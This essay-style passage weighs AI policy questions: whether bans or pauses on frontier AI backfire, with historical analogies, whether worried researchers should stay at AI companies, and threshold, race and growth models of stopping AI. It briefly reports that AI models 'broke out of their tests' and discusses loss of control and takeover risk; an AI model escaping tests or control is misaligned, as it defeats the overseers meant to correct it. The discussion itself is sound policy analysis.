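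AI rules can avoid much of this problem if they apply only above a certain amount of computing power, because few academic groups train models near the frontier. The risk is greater under a strict ban such as MIRI's draft treaty, which would forbid whole lines of research regardless of the group's size. A university would be more likely to obey such a ban than a secret military project would.

### Worldwide bans and secret programmes

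The Soviet biological weapons programme is the worst precedent for a worldwide ban. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty that banned developing or making them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the leak in 1992.

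The United States kept its promise under the biological weapons treaty, while the Soviet Union used the opportunity to get ahead. People fear the same would happen if the United States and China agreed to stop AI development and only the United States did. However, the treaty provided for no inspections, and a biological weapons laboratory is easy to disguise as a vaccine factory. An American weapons programme also probably would not have made the Soviet one safer, because the two would have been secret from each other and neither could have learned from the other's precautions.

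The ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, worked much better. Fairly few companies made them, substitutes were available, and scientists could measure the gases in the air. After governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, production fell almost to zero. In 2018 scientists found from air measurements that someone was making one of the banned gases again. They traced much of the gas to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

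Participants in the 2023 debate drew opposite lessons from such cases. Gerald Monroe thought nuclear weapons showed that a pause was impossible, since many countries had built them. David Manheim replied that more countries would have built them without treaties, and he pointed to the bans on CFCs and human cloning. Belrose objected that the ban on chemical weapons is weak evidence about AI, because AI would be far more useful to the countries that built it. This is the best reason to discount the successes, because governments find it easy to give up something of little use to them, and few people expected CFCs to give a country a military advantage.

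### Evidence from alcohol and drugs

Prohibition drove careful producers out of the American alcohol business. When it began in 1920, lawful brewers and distillers closed or changed their products, and criminals took over much of the trade. People switched from beer to spirits, which are easier to hide, and many were poisoned by badly made liquor or by industrial alcohol to which manufacturers had added toxins on government orders.

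Prohibition had also reduced drinking. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption first fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose to between 60 and 70 per cent within several years. If consumption settled at 65 per cent, the average drink would have had to become about one and a half times as harmful for total harm to return to its old level. At 30 per cent, it would have had to become more than three times as harmful. As in the example of the 100 researchers, the more people obey a ban, the more dangerous the remaining activity has to become before the ban backfires. This calculation leaves out the violence of the illegal trade, which was one reason for repeal in 1933.

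Drug prohibition has had a similar effect on what people sell. Fentanyl is much stronger than heroin, so smugglers can fit many more doses in a small package, but a small mixing error can kill the buyer. Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids were involved in more than two-thirds of American overdose deaths in 2022.

Harm-reduction programmes have a good record on the outcomes they target. Lucy Platt and colleagues combined the available studies in 2017 and found that substitution treatment, such as methadone, roughly halved the risk of catching hepatitis C. Substitution treatment and easy access to clean needles together reduced the risk by about three-quarters. In Vancouver, overdose deaths close to a supervised injection site fell by 35 per cent after it opened in 2003, compared with 9 per cent in the rest of the city.

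These programmes help users while the law still forbids the trade, so their success is not evidence that governments should let careful companies make a dangerous product. The return of licensed brewers after 1933 is a closer parallel, because they replaced most of the bootleggers and sold something much less likely to poison anyone. The parallel is limited because AI developers do not yet know how to make much more capable systems safe, whereas brewers already knew how to make safe beer.

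### Where AI differs

A ban on frontier AI would be easier to enforce than drug prohibition because frontier AI has few producers and they depend on specialised chips. When the police arrest a heroin dealer, another can take over the next day, whereas a new frontier developer needs years and billions of dollars. This would make it harder for careless AI developers to replace careful ones, at least until training becomes much cheaper.

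Many people think adults should be free to risk drinking a bootlegger's liquor, but an AI system that escaped control would endanger everyone else too. Governments usually have more reason to forbid an activity that threatens bystanders, even if the ban makes the activity riskier for those who continue.

The most important difference is that an AI catastrophe might be irreversible. The United States could try Prohibition for 13 years, see the results and repeal it. Doctors can count infections and adjust a needle programme. If careless developers lost control of a superintelligence, nobody could choose a better policy afterwards. This makes even a few violators of an AI ban more worrying than a few bootleggers, but it also makes it more dangerous to let the whole field continue in the hope that its careful members will improve the rest.

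Costly rules that drive out small groups, and boycotts by worried researchers, are therefore the restrictions most likely to backfire. A boycott is riskier still if companies can easily replace the people who leave. A ban in the United States alone would be less likely to backfire, as long as the country kept control of its chips and methods. If the lawsuit in California succeeded, less careful American developers could hire staff from the five companies it covers. Lawmakers can weaken the selection effect by putting the duty on owners of large chip clusters, since inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can judge whether a researcher is telling the truth.

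## Whether a worried researcher should stay at a frontier company or leave

Even if a boycott by worried researchers could backfire, each of them still has to decide whether to keep working for a company they think is dangerous. Philosophers have argued about this kind of choice since 1973, when Bernard Williams described a chemist called George in *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished his PhD, is in poor health and can't find a job. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such research, the older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that a rival with no such scruples will take the job and probably advance the research faster.

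Utilitarians judge an act only by its consequences. Williams thinks they would have to say that George should obviously take the job. Many people would doubt this, because they believe that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", more than for what other people do.

George's case raises three questions that people often run together when they argue about AI companies:

- Replaceability: how much would his refusal change what the laboratory does?
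- Complicity: would he share the blame for the weapons, even if the laboratory would have made them without him?
- Signal: what would his choice tell other people about the work?

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover discusses replaceability in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He notes that "someone else will do it" could excuse almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since somebody will always take the job. But he judges acts by their consequences, so he can't simply dismiss the excuse. He replies that a person who refuses a job has to count all the effects of refusing, not only who fills the post.

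George could do something more useful if he refused the job. His rival probably doesn't choose work for its benefit to society, and so would be less likely to use the time well if George got the job. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on what both people would do in each case.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worried AI researcher who leaves a company would do 5 units of good a year at an outside organisation, and that the person hired to replace them would otherwise have taken a software job with no effect on AI risk. In a safety job at the company, the worried researcher would do 6 units of good a year and the replacement 2. In a job making models more capable, the worried researcher would do 8 units of harm a year and the replacement 10.

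| Job at the company | Total if the worried researcher stays | Total if the worried researcher leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6 + 0 = 6 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Capabilities | −8 + 0 = −8 | −10 + 5 = −5 |

In both rows the company becomes more dangerous when the researcher leaves, but the total improves because of the outside work. That work has to be worth more than 4 units to justify leaving the safety job and more than 2 to justify leaving the capabilities job.

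Glover also considers the effect on colleagues, who may think better of weapons research if a scientist they respect takes a weapons job. A refusal on principle can slightly improve the moral climate, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who took the job intending to work slowly would have to deceive people constantly, and Glover doubts that anyone can keep such dishonesty out of the rest of their life.

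He admits that these effects will not always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. But most researchers at frontier companies have well-paid alternatives. Some are also famous enough for their resignation to make the news, whereas Williams thought George's choice was too private to set a precedent.

### Sharing the blame

A frontier company employs so many people that one person's work may seem too small to matter. This is a problem for anyone who judges acts only by their consequences. As Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?*, such a person can't condemn an act that makes no difference, even if many such acts together do great harm.

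Glover answers with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from each of 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, if 1,000 employees together bring a dangerous AI system forward by a year, on average each has brought it forward by about nine hours. Safety staff can likewise claim a share of any delay they cause.

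This principle deals with small contributions and does not settle what to do when a replacement would make the same contribution. Williams and Glover disagree about that case. A utilitarian might tell George to ignore his distress at making weapons, because the distress is irrational if taking the job is right. Williams says that people who treat their moral feelings as mere unpleasant experiences lose their integrity, because those feelings are part of how they judge right and wrong. Glover replies that people can decide on reflection that some of their moral feelings are mistaken without losing their integrity. He also thinks that someone who refuses to take part in something bad, even though others suffer for the refusal, may care too much about their own virtue.

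Both arguments have some force for an AI researcher. Complicity is a strong reason to leave for someone whose job is to make models more capable, because they are doing the work they fear. A safety researcher does not commit the same wrong just by working at the same company, but may still help the company commit it.

### The case for leaving

Yoshua Bengio addressed his October 2026 letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He writes that for years he believed whatever he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would deal with them in time.

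Bengio concedes that people at frontier companies have "real reasons to continue", especially their access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects each company's claim that it must win the race because only it would behave morally. Bengio has an interest in whether these researchers leave, since his nonprofit, LawZero, wants to hire them, and he says openly that it needs them.

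His letter quotes Jacob Coxon, who announced his resignation from Anthropic on 7 September. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were trying to be first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

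Coxon told Time magazine that a kind of fatalism kept his colleagues in their jobs. He said they had accepted that the AI race was happening, so they concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of losing control.

This kind of fatalism can be self-fulfilling. If everyone stays because everyone else will, the race continues even if most of them want it to stop. Glover calls it a "spiral" when each person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same way. A public resignation could start one, but he warns that people usually can't tell how many it would take.

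Other critics argue that most safety work at frontier companies enables or excuses further scaling without solving the hardest parts of alignment. A company may also forbid its staff to publish a useful discovery. The critics doubt that insiders could raise the alarm when it matters most, because companies will probably show the most worrying evidence only to senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, and there may never be a single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders. They also point out that anyone who can get such a job could do good research elsewhere.

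Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, adds that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Managers can also order safety staff to do work they never signed up for. Ellen wants organisations that give career advice to stop recommending these jobs, so that the whole community sees that the companies have not kept their side of the bargain. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, which lists such jobs, replied that working at these companies, even outside safety teams, can be the best step for some people.

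### The case for staying

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that describes the character its Claude models should have. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He agrees with much of what Bengio says. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, thinks no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and says a wiser world would not allow Anthropic to build it. In his view, the only serious justification for trying is that someone else might build it anyway.

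Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. Frontier companies are unusually well placed to study alarming behaviour in the newest models, share evidence of danger and support good regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this comparison could mislead him, because if Anthropic didn't exist, its staff would be doing something else, perhaps something better. He is also wary of relying on the company to do the right thing when doing so would seriously damage its business.

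Carlsmith's decision doesn't depend on Anthropic being good for the world. Someone who joins an organisation normally strengthens what it is already doing, so joining a harmful one usually does harm. But Carlsmith thinks a particular person's work can do good even at a harmful organisation. He knows safety researchers at institutions he trusts much less than Anthropic, and he believes they are right to be there.

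Some people say that anyone worried about AI should work only on restraining it, from outside the companies. Carlsmith supports restraint, but replies that a slowdown gives safety research more time, so someone has to do that research. Companies can also promote restraint, for instance by publishing evidence of danger.

He took precautions against the ways a company can change the people who work for it. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about AI in general as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He tries to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave, or to see his Anthropic shares fall in value. If he could no longer write publicly as he wants to, he would regard that as a strong reason to leave. He also published his doubts so nobody would mistake his move for a full endorsement of the company.

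One reader said the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and complained that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, working for an international treaty. Carlsmith's reasons suit his own job better than most, because few people could do it as well, and more is lost when someone hard to replace leaves useful work. An engineer who makes training faster can't rely on the same argument, because being hard to replace in harmful work is a reason to leave.

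Another reason to stay is that the most concerned people tend to leave first, as in the boycott discussed in the previous section. If researchers who "truly prioritize safety" followed Bengio's appeal, their companies would lose the people most likely to object to a reckless plan. One of Ellen's readers argued that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so it matters whether someone there keeps making the case for caution. This reader thought a worried engineer might even be more persuasive than a safety specialist, because colleagues expect warnings from the specialist.

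Employees have the most influence when they act together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. He returned within days, and Fortune (2024) reports that three board members focused on safety lost their seats. Employees could make the same threat to stop a dangerous training run, but people who have already resigned can't join them. By early September, more than 1,300 employees had signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, which suggests that many would at least consider acting together.

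### Benton's third course

A researcher can also leave a frontier company and keep watching it. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluation group METR. Benton thinks merely holding AI progress at today's pace could help, and that people can build the technical tools to do it. Political will is missing, and so is legal cover for companies that agree to hold back.

Benton doubts that this political will can appear while outsiders cannot see what the companies are doing. A company could lose control of its systems, or let them start improving themselves rapidly, without the public knowing. METR's work can show that independent checks are possible. Benton also wants companies to disclose how fast capabilities are growing, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders verify that their safety frameworks meet minimum standards.

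A researcher who joins an outside evaluator such as METR keeps some of the access that Bengio concedes is valuable, without helping to build any company's product. The researcher can also influence several companies, since METR has reviewed both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety work. But an evaluator can't retrain a model or cancel a launch, and a company can withdraw access unless the law requires it.

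### What earlier departures changed

The most consequential departure so far came in 2020 and 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, now a frontier company itself. They cited concerns about governance, according to 10News. Anthropic wrote the safety policy that OpenAI and others later imitated, but it also became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. It now pushes the frontier, though Carlsmith notes some evidence that early investors believed it had committed not to. Whether the founders were right to leave therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic has made the race safer or faster. Nobody knows how much they could have changed at OpenAI if they had stayed.

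Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI lost about half of its safety-focused staff in a few months of 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on aligning superintelligence, complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" and moved to Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded his team less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company then had. The co-founder John Schulman also moved to Anthropic, while Ilya Sutskever started his own company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks.

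OpenAI set up a smaller team in 2024 to keep its work true to its founding mission. In February 2026 the company dissolved this team of seven too, though the team's leader said its research was "wrapping up" (Tech Brew, 2026). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* had already described a similar pattern at other technology companies, where executives favour a safety team for a while, then lose interest and cut its funding. Some members speak out, and the company breaks up the team and declares its work to be everyone's responsibility.

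The exits of 2024 brought one clear improvement. Former employees revealed that OpenAI could take away their shares unless they promised not to criticise it, and the company dropped the practice. Anthropic has also abandoned secret agreements of this kind.

Later comparisons slightly favour Anthropic, which gained researchers, over OpenAI, which lost them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ for safety and OpenAI a C. But these grades don't measure the effect of the departures. If OpenAI was already giving less weight to safety, that would explain both the resignations and its lower grade. Anthropic had also presented itself as the more careful company for years before Leike arrived.

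Staff numbers and commitments are not much better evidence. Companies define safety work differently, and people may continue their research after a team dissolves. In 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, although it had recruited some of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers. Models from both companies broke out of their tests that summer. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

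Researchers who resigned individually have usually issued warnings but brought about no visible change in policy. Steven Adler left OpenAI and said in January 2025 that even a responsible company could not stop others from cutting corners (Fortune, 2025). Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril".

Coxon's resignation may have achieved more. Amodei called for a slower pace five days after Coxon announced it, though he gave other reasons, so Coxon can't take all the credit. Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic also publicly supported some of Coxon's claims. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of extinction, and Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their support made the resignation harder to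 dismiss as one person's grievance, which suggests that a researcher who leaves may depend on others who stay to confirm the warning.

### How freely insiders can speak

On 9 October 2026, the day after Bengio published his letter, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

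The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals would discourage open disagreement, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

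OpenAI did not say exactly what the three had done, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Either way, people who talk to METR may now worry that they could lose their jobs over a mistake. In 2024, OpenAI had also fired two researchers for alleged leaks, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

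Hubinger and Marks show that insiders at Anthropic can say alarming things in public. But they gave opinions, while the dispute at OpenAI was about sensitive information, so the cases don't show that one company tolerates more dissent than the other. Sensitive information is also what outside evaluators need most. Companies could reduce the conflict by agreeing with evaluators in advance on what staff may tell them and promising not to punish staff who keep to those terms.

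### Which researchers have good reason to stay

Whether to stay depends partly on what a researcher thinks is wrong with current systems. Someone who believes the current architecture can never be made safe should not expect to succeed in aligning it. The remaining reasons to stay would be to gather evidence, warn others or persuade the company to stop. Someone who thinks only that known methods are inadequate has a better reason to stay, because access to the newest models may help in finding new methods.

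For capabilities researchers who share these fears, the case for leaving is much stronger. Their work brings the danger closer, and many could do useful safety research elsewhere. They might stay for a short time to organise colleagues or report something specific, but they could use a vague hope of future influence to justify staying indefinitely.

Safety researchers who stay can guard against this by writing down what would make them leave and showing it to someone outside the company. The list might include an order to move to capabilities work, a ban on publishing evidence of danger, or a launch that went ahead despite a serious warning from their team. A friend with no shares in the company would more easily notice when one of these had happened.

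## When stopping is better than continuing

When a researcher leaves a frontier company, one person's work changes. If the whole field stopped, the world would gain time to make AI safer but would go without better AI during the stop. An attempt to stop the field could also fail and put less careful developers in the lead.

### What extra time would buy

In 2023 Nora Belrose argued that a pause would achieve very little, because alignment research works by trial and error. Researchers see how a model misbehaves, change its training and check the result. During a pause they could do this only with models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. Her evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory and ran toy experiments instead, and Belrose thinks much of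 the theory misled later researchers. She expected a pause to lead to another period like that one.

According to *Pause For Thought*, Daniel Filan replied that the early theory got some things right, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom even described something like the direction alignment research later took. Researchers in a pause would also still have interesting models to study, even with no new ones, because they could keep working on every model that already existed.

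Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023, but thinks current models give researchers plenty to study. Belrose's argument is therefore weak just after a large advance, when researchers have barely begun to study the new model, and grows stronger as they learn what they can from it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives illustrative rates at which safety research might reduce risk. He expects a "safety windfall" when artificial general intelligence (AGI) first exists. He does not define AGI precisely, but the term usually means AI about as capable as a person at nearly all mental work. In his main scenarios, safety research then removes the remaining risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years after that. At the 5 per cent rate, a 50 per cent risk would fall to 35 per cent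 in the first four months and 26 per cent a year later, but would still be 20 per cent after five more years. These rates are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a short pause at the right moment provides most of the safety benefit of a long one.

Governments could also use a pause to set up a more durable policy, such as an international agreement. Larsen and Dean suggest doing this with the year that their cap on computing power might gain, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. A pause too short to solve alignment could therefore still be worthwhile if it led to a longer one.

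### The jump after a pause

Some of the time gained by a pause may be lost if better chips accumulate during it and AI advances suddenly when it ends. Belrose noted that the computing power a given sum buys had doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after ten years. She thinks sudden progress is the main source of danger. When progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested models to help check slightly stronger ones, but after a sudden advance, no existing model would be close enough to the new one to help.

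Larsen and colleagues, who raised a similar worry about a loss limit, accept that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem, including a cap on computing power for research, since companies could quickly switch the chips back to research. But they argue that a build-up does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and that governments could avoid the jump by keeping the limits or lifting them gradually.

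Much depends on timing. Suppose a dangerous system is 24 months away at the normal pace, and companies pause for 12 months, then work at double speed until they catch up with their original schedule.

| Course | Dangerous system arrives | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 24 | None |
| Pause now, then double speed | Month 24 | None |
| Pause in month 22, then double speed | Month 35 | 11 months |
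| Pause now, then normal speed | Month 36 | 12 months |

The early pause followed by a rush compresses two years of development into one, so it is worse than no pause unless researchers learn a lot during the pause. The late pause keeps most of its benefit because companies have only two months of progress left to make. They would still pass the danger point at double speed, so the late pause is safe only if researchers have used the time well.

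Belrose doubted that governments would lift a pause gradually. She expected countries outside the pause to start catching up, which would create political pressure to end it quickly. This is a strong objection to a pause in a few countries. It is weaker against a worldwide ban that also restricts chips and research, as MIRI's treaty would, although such a ban is much harder to get.

### A model of the choice

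A small model can show when an attempt at a ban is worth the risk of failure. It is only illustrative, and its inputs are invented:

- q is the chance that the current architecture cannot be made safe.
- c is the chance of catastrophe if it cannot.
- s is the chance of catastrophe under careful developers if it can be made safe, and t is the chance under careless ones.
- w is the chance that an attempted ban works.
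- K is the cost of a working ban, including the lost benefits of AI. It is in the same units as the risks, so a K of 0.05 is as bad as a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

If careful developers continue, the risk is qc + (1 − q)s. If a ban fails and leaves careless developers in front, the risk is qc + (1 − q)t. If the ban works, the cost is K. Attempting a ban is therefore better when

wK + (1 − w)[qc + (1 − q)t] < qc + (1 − q)s,

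which rearranges to

w > (1 − q)(t − s) / [qc + (1 − q)t − K],

provided that K is smaller than the risk after a failed ban. If it isn't, no ban is worth attempting.

The next table uses c = 0.9, s = 0.05, t = 0.2 and K = 0.05.

| Chance the architecture cannot be made safe (q) | Risk if careful developers continue | Risk after a failed ban | Chance of working that a ban needs |
|---|---|---|---|
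| 10% | 13.5% | 27% | 61% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 55% | 15% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 83% | 2% |

The required chance falls so fast as q rises because careful developers can reduce only part of the risk, and that part shrinks. When q is 10 per cent, they cut the total risk in half, from 27 to 13.5 per cent, and a failed ban loses that reduction. When q is 90 per cent, they lower the risk by only 1.5 percentage points, so a failed ban adds very little risk, while a successful one lowers it from 81.5 per cent to the equivalent of 5 per cent.

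The same formula can be used to find how high q must be to justify attempting a ban, given the ban's chance of success. Someone who thinks a ban has a 10 per cent chance of working should support the attempt if they put q above about 61 per cent. If they think the chance is 30 per cent, a q of 29 per cent is enough. Two people who agree on a ban's chance of working can therefore disagree about whether to attempt one, because they read the evidence on current systems differently.

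### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes either K or t and keeps the other values the same.

| Assumption changed | Needed at q = 10% | Needed at q = 50% | Needed at q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 15% | 2% |
| Ban costs more (K = 0.1) | 79% | 17% | 2% |
| Ban costs much more (K = 0.2) | Never worthwhile | 21% | 2% |
| Careless developers less dangerous (t = 0.1) | 35% | 6% | 1% |
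| Careless developers more dangerous (t = 0.4) | 79% | 29% | 4% |

The loss caused by a ban, K, matters most to people who are optimistic about the technology. If q is 10 per cent and K is 0.2, even a ban that was certain to work would be a mistake, because continuing carries a risk of only 13.5 per cent. Scott Alexander's fear that a century without AI would probably end badly could justify a K as high as 0.5 for a permanent ban. With K at 0.5, a ban is not worth attempting if q is 50 per cent, but if q is 90 per cent, a 5 per cent chance of working is more than enough to justify the attempt.

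The value of t depends on how much difference care makes and on who remains in the field after a failed ban. If a failed ban drove out careful researchers, as in the example of the 100 researchers, t would rise and the ban would need a better chance of success.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer, including the harm a failed ban might do, for instance by causing a war over a secret data centre. If that added 5 percentage points to the risk after failure, the required chance at a q of 90 per cent would rise from 2 to 8 per cent. That is still low, but a pessimist could no longer treat a failed attempt as adding almost no risk.

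It also treats the ban as permanent, whereas a pause could give researchers time to make the architecture safe. Suppose q is 50 per cent and a two-year pause would lower it to 40 per cent, after which careful developers would continue. The risk would fall from 47.5 to 39 per cent. Subtracting 0.8 points for two years of lost benefits, at the rate calculated earlier for a one-year delay, leaves a gain of 7.7 points. If a failed pause did as much harm as a failed ban, a pause would need a 49 per cent chance of working to be worth trying. But companies that had tried to pause for two years would probably keep more of their careful staff and more of their lead than after a failed ban. If a failed pause did only 2 points of harm, a 21 per cent chance would be enough.

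The model also leaves out switching and pacing. A ban that exempted a safer design would have a lower K, because people could still get many of AI's benefits if the design succeeded. Pacing would keep careful developers in front while lowering the risk somewhat, so it could be better than either choice in the model, especially when q is low.

### Models of a race

The threshold model assumes a given level of carelessness among developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careless a race would make them. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works is equal to the team's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes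 a disaster.

Teams also differ from a single cautious planner because they mind losing. The enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams produce a 50 per cent chance of disaster and five teams an 80 per cent chance. Halving the enmity lowers these to zero and 60 per cent. A high µ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

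The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows anyone's capability, 33 per cent when each team knows its own, and 42 per cent when everyone knows everything. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their loss curves, which competitors can use to judge how close they are. Publishing them could make the race more dangerous if it continues, but the companies would also need such figures to agree on a limit. Armstrong and colleagues note that coordination could let teams escape the race to the bottom.

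"Racing to the Precipice" recommends building trust and merging teams, but its model cannot show whether a ban would be better, because it assumes that someone always builds the AI. It also assumes that a team taking full precautions always succeeds, which is the same as setting q to zero.

Later race models let teams choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), the outcome depends on how much faster unsafe teams work and how likely they are to suffer a disaster. If unsafe teams work one and a half times as fast, everyone does better when all teams work safely once the chance of disaster exceeds 33 per cent. But teams that copy their successful rivals mostly ignore safety until that chance exceeds 78 per cent. Between those values, outside pressure to work safely could make all the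 teams better off.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which an agreement to work safely can sometimes hold without enforcement. Suppose an unsafe company has a 70 per cent chance of losing everything. Two companies that always work safely earn 59 points each. If one of them switches to unsafe work, its average falls to about 36, so it has no reason to cheat. But if both are already unsafe, they average about 20 each, and a company that switched to safe work alone would earn only 5.4. Each company therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. This holds when the chance of losing everything is between about 52 and 92 per cent. Below that range, a company gains by breaking the agreement, so the agreement needs enforcement.

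In one game study, people who fell behind tended to turn to unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used the same kind of game with AI models as the players, and the models followed more extreme strategies than people did.

In both of these games, a disaster ruins only the company that took the risk. An AI catastrophe would also ruin the careful company, so its own caution would protect it less and it would have more reason to want a binding agreement.

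### Economic growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, leaves rivalry out and asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. People should keep using it until

v = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's spending. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person spends about $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. With these numbers they should stop when v reaches 10.

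How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. If each doubling of income benefits people equally, which economists call log utility, v reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefit falls faster, as many economists assume, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, so they should not start under either assumption.

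In a second version of the model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts AI. If the value of extra money falls at the faster rate as people get richer, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for growth alone, but up to 29 per cent if AI also halves the death rate. Halving the death rate raises the limit this much because a longer life remains valuable to people who are already rich, while more money adds little.

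Jones's model leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer, though the paper mentions it. Houlden extended the model to include pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024). The original calculation contained an error, and in a 2025 correction, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### The timing of superintelligence

Bostrom's paper goes further than Jones's in weighing longer lives against the risk. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, he assumes, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, and x is the chance that everyone dies, launching gives a longer expected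 life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Like K, each of these limits is the risk at which using AI and giving it up for ever are equally good. Using them as K in the threshold model, with the other original values unchanged, shows how much the case for a permanent ban depends on AI's potential benefits.

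| What AI would provide | K | Needed at q = 10% | Needed at q = 50% | Needed at q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: faster growth only | 0.049 | 61% | 15% | 2% |
| Jones: faster growth and half the death rate | 0.29 | Never worthwhile | 29% | 3% |
| Bostrom: 20 extra years of life | 0.33 | Never worthwhile | 35% | 3% |
| Bostrom: 1,400 years of life | 0.97 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

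The first two rows use the assumption that extra money loses value faster as wealth grows. For someone who puts q at 90 per cent, continuing is better than a ban only if it could lead to lives lasting many centuries.

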